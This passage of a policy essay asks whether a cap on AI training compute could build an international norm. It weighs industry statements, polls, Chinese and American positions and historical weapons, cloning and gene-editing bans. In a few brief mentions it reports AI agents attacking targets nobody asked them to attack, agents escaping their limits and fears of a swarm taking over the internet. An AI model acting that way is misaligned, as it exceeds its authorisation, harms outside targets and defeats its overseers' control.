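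Those executives took a different position a year later. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He said he changed his mind because AI was increasingly building its own successors and because, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

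Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

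His proposal would make it wrong to improve AI faster than safeguards can keep up, but he did not ask anyone to stop training models. The proposal comes close to the wider norm, but it is hard to apply because a company can always claim that its safeguards are adequate. The outside evaluators are supposed to deal with that problem.

Competitors responded favorably to the essay. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about the pace and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Sharma (2026) adds in *From AI race to AI brakes* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked the essay to his own plan for an industry body that would test models before release. Altman also wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", rejecting in advance the excuse a developer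 would be most likely to give.

Statements like these are easy to make. Musk signed an open letter in 2023 that asked for a pause in AI development, and he founded an AI company the same year. Restraint is more convincing when a company gives something up, and there was a little of that. OpenAI had stopped training its GPT-6 Astra model for just over two weeks, and in September its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold while it put new safeguards in place. No law required either delay, but OpenAI's own agents had caused the Hugging Face incident, so it had legal and regulatory reasons for caution as well as moral ones.

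Some employees gave up more than their companies did by leaving their jobs. Jacob Coxon, a scientist at Anthropic, resigned in September after warning that it and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". Jon Benton had left the same company shortly before, complaining that developers invest too little in safety. If Nadler is right about the influence of colleagues, resignations may sway other engineers more than chief executives' essays do. But two departures are very few, and the news doesn't cover employees who stay because they aren't worried.

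### Objections in Washington and Beijing

Trump has treated leadership in AI as something to be won. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland in September, and he said much the same at the White House after the Shenzhen summit. At the summit he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation". He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He seems willing to accept safety rules as long as they don't slow anyone down much.

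Other critics distrust the people asking for restraint. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, questioned Amodei's motives. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, since a slowdown would suit a company already near the front. But Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators applied to itself first, and would have been a poor way to gain an advantage if rivals had refused to follow.

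Chinese commentators have a similar suspicion about the United States. Asia Times (2026) reported before the September summit that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage. They expected tighter American controls whatever happened at the talks. On November 16, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips rented in other countries. Beijing could easily see an American proposal to cap training as another export control, and the cap would also freeze China's position while it was behind.

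Not everyone in China takes this view. After the leaders' May summit, a commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. In November, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that AI might improve itself so quickly that it threatened human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

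The essay matters because the party controls the journal, so officials can now repeat the warning without much political risk. It is weaker evidence of what China would give up. A government that believes AI might kill everyone can still conclude that it should build the technology first, and more carefully than its rival. Many American executives have reasoned in roughly this way about China.

### What do the polls measure?

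*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), by the polling center AP-NORC, reports that 64 percent of US adults held that view in October, including majorities of both parties, while 8 percent thought development was too slow. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

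People can fear earthquakes without blaming anyone for them, so concern alone isn't a norm. The AP-NORC answer is closer to a norm because respondents were judging a speed that developers choose. Responses to a 2025 poll commissioned by the Future of Life Institute were closer still, with 64 percent of Americans saying that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. But the Institute is a campaign group, and respondents did not have to weigh a ban against the prospect of China building such a system first. In the experiments on nuclear weapons, people showed much less restraint once they had something to lose by it.

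Opinion also varies by region. In Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. A norm supported most strongly in Western democracies would do little to restrain a Chinese developer, and American voters might abandon it if they noticed that it wasn't restraining Chinese developers.

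### Which norm has moved?

Of the norms among governments, human control over grave decisions has advanced the most, though mostly in what they say. Two American presidents from opposing parties have reached some agreement on it with Xi, and the subject has widened from nuclear launch to military decisions in general. This is consistent with spillover from the narrow 2024 Lima statement, but we would expect it even without that statement, because in the meantime armies used AI to choose targets in Gaza and Iran, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their limits, and diplomats went on arguing about autonomous weapons. Records of the preparations for Shenzhen could help separate these causes if they showed officials building on the Lima wording.

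Governments' actions have changed less, or in the other direction. The United States helped remove the human check on targets from the expert text and is setting up a command for autonomous warfare. No army is known to have given up an effective weapon because a machine would choose the targets.

The norm against uncontrollable superintelligence has gained more support among developers and the public than among governments. In Washington, individual legislators have taken it up. Representative Yassamin Ansari called in November for Congress to ban superintelligence, after Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. No international agreement produced this support, because none exists on superintelligence, and alarm has come before agreement, as Guest expected.

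The norm against using AI for mass harm has hardly changed. It had less room to grow because people already condemned attacks on hospitals and power grids, whatever tools the attackers used. The United States and China have not jointly renounced AI-driven attacks on critical infrastructure, the first step Scher and colleagues propose. In the interview where he announced the Shenzhen understanding, Bessent also blamed "dangerous" Chinese models for AI-based attacks and said the best defense was for American labs to stay ahead.

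## Under what conditions would a training cap build a norm?

Some limited rules have helped build wider norms, while others collapsed or had little lasting effect. Several researchers have compared such cases to find out why. None of them studied a cap on training compute, but the conditions they identified offer a rough way to judge whether one would build a norm before any government adopts it.

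### Why did armies keep some rules and break others?

When the Second World War began, international rules restricted three kinds of attack: sinking merchant ships without warning, bombing civilians, and using gas. Legro (1997), in *Which norms matter?*, compared how the three rules fared. He needed to judge the strength of each norm without looking at whether armies later obeyed it, so he used three measures:

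- Specificity is how clearly a rule defines what it forbids.
- Durability is how long the rule has existed and how well it has survived challenges.
- Concordance is how widely governments accept it in treaties and diplomacy.

By these measures, the submarine rule was the strongest. In a 1936 protocol, the main naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before getting its crew and passengers to safety. The rule on gas came second, and the rule on bombing was the weakest, since governments had never adopted the detailed code that lawyers drafted for them in the 1920s.

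The submarine rule soon collapsed, though it should have lasted longest if strong norms produce restraint. A German submarine sank the British liner *Athenia* on the day Britain declared war, and within a year Germany was routinely sinking merchant ships without warning. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. By contrast, Britain and Germany largely avoided bombing each other's cities for several months, and neither used gas on the other at all.

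Legro found that military culture, meaning an organization's prevailing ideas about how to fight, explained this pattern better than the strength of the norms did. German submariners saw their boats as weapons against trade, so the rule forbade what they had trained to do. The British navy, which cared most about battleships and gave submarines a minor role, was slower to abandon the rule. Britain's air force believed in bombing an enemy's homeland, whereas most armies saw gas as a nuisance that hindered a fast offensive.

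Norms may still have had an effect. Price and Tannenwald argue that armies neglected gas partly because of the legal and moral objections to it, so the norm may have been passed on through military culture. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that states also found the submarine rule hard to follow in a real war. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its main advantage and exposed itself to attack.

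Legro's finding is still a bad sign for a training cap, even though a cap would be highly specific and might win wide formal support. The leading AI companies have grown by training ever larger models, and many of their engineers have built careers on it. A cap would forbid these companies from doing what they do best, as the 1936 protocol did to German submariners. A company that specialized in small, cheap models would find a cap much easier to obey.

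### What makes an activity easy to give up?

Most other researchers begin with the weapon rather than the organization that uses it. Scharre and Lamberth ask whether states want a limit and whether one could work. Governments weigh a weapon's military value against its horribleness, which includes both the suffering and the instability it causes. A limit can work if it is clear, states can comply and check on one another, and only a few states need to take part.

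Military value matters most in this account. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, yet states have kept them because they are far more powerful. In 1139 a church council forbade using crossbows against Christians, but by the end of the century armies were using them widely.

Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, reached a similar conclusion from a review of attempted bans. Most of the bans that failed were on weapons that were extremely effective and could do something no other weapon could. For example, states were fairly willing to ban bombing from balloons, but much less willing after the airplane was invented. Crootof thinks useful weapons can still be banned, since gas has proved useful in many situations and the ban on it is among the more effective ones.

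Crootof also gives some evidence that a ban can change how people see a weapon. Military manuals now usually justify the ban on germ weapons by citing their indiscriminate harm rather than the treaty. Officers may have accepted this reason so fully that they no longer need to cite the treaty. But the manuals' writers might have thought these weapons indiscriminate even without a treaty.

Scharre and Lamberth doubt that disapproval restrains armies during war, and think fear of retaliation matters more. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-toothed bayonet after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers who carried one. Fear of retaliation could also sustain a training cap, if each government expected that resuming large runs would lead its rival to do the same immediately. The cap would then last as long as the threat was credible, even if no one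 disapproved of large training runs.

Danger alone doesn't make a ban likely. Human Rights Watch has argued that the revolutionary potential of autonomous weapons makes a preemptive ban more pressing, but Crootof thinks it also gives states a reason to refuse one. Of the 12 conditions that she and Sean Watts identified, she found that only the engagement of campaigners favored a ban on autonomous weapons. Superintelligence raises the same difficulty, because the power that would make it a threat to everyone also makes it look useful for winning a war.

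### Why the land mine campaign is hard to copy

Campaigners can sometimes create revulsion toward a weapon. By the 1980s, armies had come to regard anti-personnel mines as ordinary weapons. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) describes how campaigners changed this with hospital data, photographs of people who had lost limbs, and studies showing that mines had little effect on the outcome of wars. The campaign against blinding lasers had no victims to show, but people could easily imagine going blind.

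Rosert and Sauer compared these two campaigns with the one against autonomous weapons, and concluded that the newer campaign was copying methods that did not suit it. Autonomy is not a recognizable object like a mine, but a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, in varying degrees. An autonomous drone may look exactly like one that a pilot controls remotely. Autonomy also causes no distinctive injury, since a bullet does the same damage whether a person or a machine fires it.

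The campaign's main legal argument was that machines could not tell civilians from soldiers, which connected the weapons to an established rule. But this argument fails if the machines improve. The name "killer robots" attracts attention, but it also makes the problem sound like science fiction, so opponents can dismiss it as premature.

Rosert and Sauer would instead argue that letting a machine decide who dies violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They would require states to keep meaningful human control over the use of force rather than ban a category of weapons. Similarly, if supporters of a training cap argue that large models are dangerous because nobody can control them, their argument will weaken each time a company demonstrates better control. An argument that no company has the right to gamble with everyone's lives would hold up better, though it would be harder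 to turn into a numerical limit.

### Scoring the earlier cases

Six conditions recur in this research and in the history of weapons bans. The table shows how seven earlier rules and a cap like the one MIRI proposes score on each condition. Scores for the earlier rules reflect the situation around the time states adopted them.

| Rule | Clear line | Existing revulsion | Low cost of restraint | Leading powers accept it | Visible violations | Organizations that keep the issue alive | What followed |
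|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No lasting norm |
| Geneva Protocol on gas, 1925 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | The norm later covered possession |
| Submarine protocol, 1936 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Collapse in wartime |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Probably some support for the taboo on use |
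| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | A public norm with secret violations |
| Blinding laser protocol, 1995 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Compliance but little widening |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | A broad norm, now weakening |
| Training cap | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Not yet adopted |

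The scores are judgements, and knowing how a case ended makes it easier to find a condition in it. Other people could reasonably score several of the conditions differently. For instance, the naval treaty scores "partly" on visible violations because rivals could count battleships but not weigh them.

The table also leaves out weapons that states gave up without a treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them had failed. Such decisions leave fewer records than treaties, so restraint may be more common than the famous cases suggest.

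A clear line does not guarantee a lasting norm. The naval treaty and the submarine protocol both drew one and had the support of the leading powers, but neither left a norm strong enough to restrain states for long. The naval treaty had no revulsion behind it, because people were proud of battleships. The submarine protocol had strong revulsion behind it after the sinkings of the First World War, but obeying it was too great a burden. Seven cases can't prove that a norm needs both revulsion and a light burden, but every norm that lasted began with at least one of them.

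Scharre and Lamberth rate whether states held back, not whether a norm formed. They rate the ban on biological weapons as generally successful with some exceptions, although one of those exceptions was the vast Soviet program. They also report that rules restricting how armies use mines failed, while the later complete ban was generally successful. This comparison suggests that simple bans work better than partial limits such as a training cap. However, the complete mine ban had a far larger campaign behind it, and several of the biggest military powers did not join.

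The naval treaty is the closest match to a training cap. Both set numerical limits on something expensive and prestigious that few people find disgusting. But all the leading powers had accepted the naval treaty, an advantage that a training cap lacks.

### How does a training cap score?

A training cap avoids one problem of definition. Scharre and Lamberth note that "no AI" is much less clear than "no gas", because people disagree about what counts as AI. "No training run above 10^24 FLOP" is far more precise. Engineers need that precision, but a norm depends on people who can recognize a violation and object to it. Few voters could say whether 10^24 FLOP is a lot, and the number would have to fall as training became more efficient.

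A training run has no visible victims. Its immediate effects are heavy electricity use and a file of numbers. People who live near data centers complain about noise, water use and power prices, and campaigners could use those complaints to win support for a cap. But a movement built on them would be satisfied if companies moved their data centers to remote areas, even if training continued without a cap.

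Restraint would also be expensive, because companies sell the models they train to customers that include hospitals, banks and armies. Most weapons bans affected a few arms manufacturers whose main customers were the governments making the rules. A cap would affect some of the world's most valuable companies, which have money to lobby against it and many satisfied users to support them.

Developers would give up less under a shared limit than under a unilateral one, because much of the value of a large run lies in staying ahead of competitors. The naval powers saved a great deal of money by scrapping battleships together. Governments could also pay companies to accept a cap. Japan's rulers did something similar with gunsmiths in the 17th century. They moved them to one city and in 1609 put them all on salaries whether or not they made guns. Gun production dwindled, and the country largely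 did without firearms for about 250 years. But Japan was at peace and isolated, and it was nearly defenseless when American warships arrived in 1853.

The best reason to think a cap could work is that governments can control chip production. Scher and colleagues consider a cap verifiable because the largest training runs need so many specialized chips, and few suppliers make them. The United States used this kind of leverage in 2020, when it cut off the Chinese company Huawei from advanced chips manufactured in Taiwan by restricting the use of American equipment to make them.

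This helps with two of the six conditions. If few countries can train the most powerful models, few need to agree, and the Cold War treaties between Washington and Moscow show that two hostile governments can follow complicated rules for years. Violations would also be easier to notice, at least with a high cap, though a cap as low as MIRI's would cover many more developers and much smaller sites. But while better detection helps governments enforce a cap, it doesn't give anyone a reason to think that large training runs are wrong.

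The cap is in a better position on organizations, because campaign groups, research institutes and government safety institutes already work on catastrophic AI, and an agreement with inspectors would add a permanent staff. But Crootof warns that campaigners are far from decisive, since decades of activism have not rid the world of nuclear weapons.

### Could an accident supply the revulsion?

Revulsion at large training runs may develop only after a cap is in place. Scharre and Lamberth note that people did not fully grasp the horror of gas or nuclear weapons until armies used them. A serious AI accident might similarly make people see the danger of large training runs, and frightened governments could then strengthen a cap already in force.

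Whether an accident strengthens the norm depends on what people blame for it. Fallout turned people against nuclear testing because the tests themselves produced it. If an AI system shut down a country's hospitals, people might blame the company that released it, the criminals who misused it or the hospitals' poor security. They would blame large-scale training only if investigators showed that the system was dangerous because of its size. If a small model that complied with the cap caused the accident, the accident would discredit the cap.

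A disaster could also make governments less willing to hold back. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, frightened Americans demanded more missiles and science, not a limit on rockets. A government that lost part of its power grid to a rival's AI might react the same way. An accident would be more likely to produce restraint, especially if it harmed people in both the United States and China.

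Waiting for an accident is a bad plan, because the public might forget a small one with few victims, and a large one could be the catastrophe that the cap was supposed to prevent. The most useful preparation would be to agree on how to investigate accidents, so that people could quickly learn whether the size of the training run had contributed.

### What happened with human cloning?

Limits on scientific research are in some ways a better comparison for a training cap than weapons bans. Research limits restrict civilians who mostly mean well, and much of the forbidden work takes place in ordinary laboratories.

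In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. People quickly realized that the method might work on humans, which horrified many of them. That November, UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, declared that human reproductive cloning should not be permitted. European countries opened a binding ban for signature in January 1998, and many other countries passed their own laws. Nearly 30 years later, there is no confirmed case of a cloned human baby, although scientists have cloned monkeys.

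The UN failed to agree on a treaty, however. In 2001 France and Germany proposed one that would ban only the cloning of babies, a practice almost every government opposed. The United States and others insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for medical research, which Britain and several other countries allowed. In 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

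The norm against cloning babies survived without a global treaty because people already found the idea repugnant and hardly anyone needed it. The attempt to extend the norm to embryo research failed, and scientists continued that work where it was legal. This is some evidence against the idea that narrow rules naturally spread. It also suggests that governments demanding a ban on every dangerous use of AI could lose an agreement on superintelligence that others would have signed.

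### What happened after the first gene-edited babies?

Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on to children. At a 2015 summit in Washington, the scientific organizers said that using it to create a pregnancy would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society. The Statement on Superintelligence later set similar conditions for AI.

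In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. He told a conference in Hong Kong that he was proud of the work. More than 100 Chinese scientists publicly condemned it, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a Chinese court found that he had forged ethical review documents, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. China later made the implantation of edited human embryos a crime.

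This is good evidence of a norm. No global treaty banned what He did, and his own country might have treated him as a hero for being first. His colleagues condemned him anyway, although Chinese scientists also had reason to distance themselves from a scandal that was damaging their reputation abroad. Some prominent researchers then called for a global moratorium, but others opposed it, and governments never agreed on one.

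The norm against heritable gene editing has stayed narrow. Few people object to doctors now treating sickle-cell disease by editing patients' blood cells, which does not affect their children. The norm may also be weakening. In 2025, American start-ups began raising money for research on editing embryos, an early sign of the commercial pressure that AI companies already face.

Several things that supported these two norms are missing for AI. Anyone can picture the child that cloning or embryo editing would produce. Biologists also depend on hospitals, public funders and journals, which can all refuse to work with someone who breaks the rules, whereas the leading AI companies need none of them. AI companies' researchers care what their colleagues think, but if one leaves over a dangerous project, a competitor can hire someone else to do the work.

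The two norms can also survive a violation. He Jiankui's experiment may have harmed the three children whose genes he edited, but it endangered no one else, and the scandal gave other scientists an opportunity to reaffirm the rule. If someone violated a norm against building uncontrollable superintelligence, there might be no opportunity to reaffirm it.

### Three ways to write the rule

The wording of an agreement could make up for some of these weaknesses. Negotiators could adopt a cap alone, a cap with a clause stating its purpose, or a limit on named capabilities.

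A bare cap would be the easiest to verify. Inspectors would have to find the chips and estimate how much training they had done, but would not have to judge what a model could do or why a company had built it. Scharre and Lamberth suggest this general approach for military AI because outsiders can't see what software is capable of. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 also used it. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads, because inspectors could identify a missile more easily than its contents.

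That treaty also shows how little stigma a technical limit may create. It removed a whole class of missiles and lasted for more than 30 years. The United States accused Russia of cheating, withdrew in August 2019, and tested a missile of the forbidden type 16 days later. Some governments and arms control groups objected, but mostly because they feared an arms race. Hardly anyone thought a missile with a range of 500 kilometers was morally worse than one with a range of 499. A bare cap on training would probably create just as little stigma.

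A limit on named capabilities would forbid systems that can, for example, design a pathogen that could cause a pandemic or copy themselves to other computers without permission. People could understand such a rule immediately, especially where it resembled the ban on biological weapons, and nobody could defend a dangerous model by saying it was small.

But it would be the hardest of the three to verify, because tests come only after training, and a model that fails one might pass with better instructions or tools. A company could remove a forbidden ability before an inspection and restore it later with a software update. Governments would argue about where ordinary biology ends and pathogen design begins. The list would also have gaps, just as the 1899 ban on gas shells did not cover gas from cylinders. Even people who strongly support a rule can't condemn violators if nobody can tell who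 is breaking it.

A cap with a purpose clause seems most likely to build a norm. The cap would give inspectors something to measure, and the clause would state why the cap mattered. Critics could cite the clause to object to a dangerous system under the limit, and governments could lower the limit without seeming to change the principle. Scharre and Lamberth offer some support for this design, finding that preemptive rules are more likely to succeed when they focus on what a weapon is for, as the laser protocol does, because technical details change.

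The cap would be just as easy to check with a purpose clause added, but accusations under that clause would be much harder to settle. A government could accuse a rival of working toward superintelligence without being able to prove it, and repeated accusations like this might damage trust in the whole agreement. The MIRI draft addresses part of the problem by presuming that anyone who exceeds the cap without permission is working toward superintelligence, but it does not settle what to do about a suspicious project that stays under the cap.

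Broad wording can also discourage states from joining. A 1907 declaration banned dropping explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". Crootof thinks more states might have ratified it without those last words, which covered airplanes before anyone knew how useful they would be. The United States and China might accept a cap but refuse a clause that could apply to technologies they haven't invented yet.

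Negotiators could reduce this risk by naming two or three capabilities in the clause as examples of what the cap is meant to prevent. The public would have something more concrete to fear than a FLOP count, and inspectors would still only have to measure compute. But every example would need the consent of governments whose own laboratories might be working on that capability.
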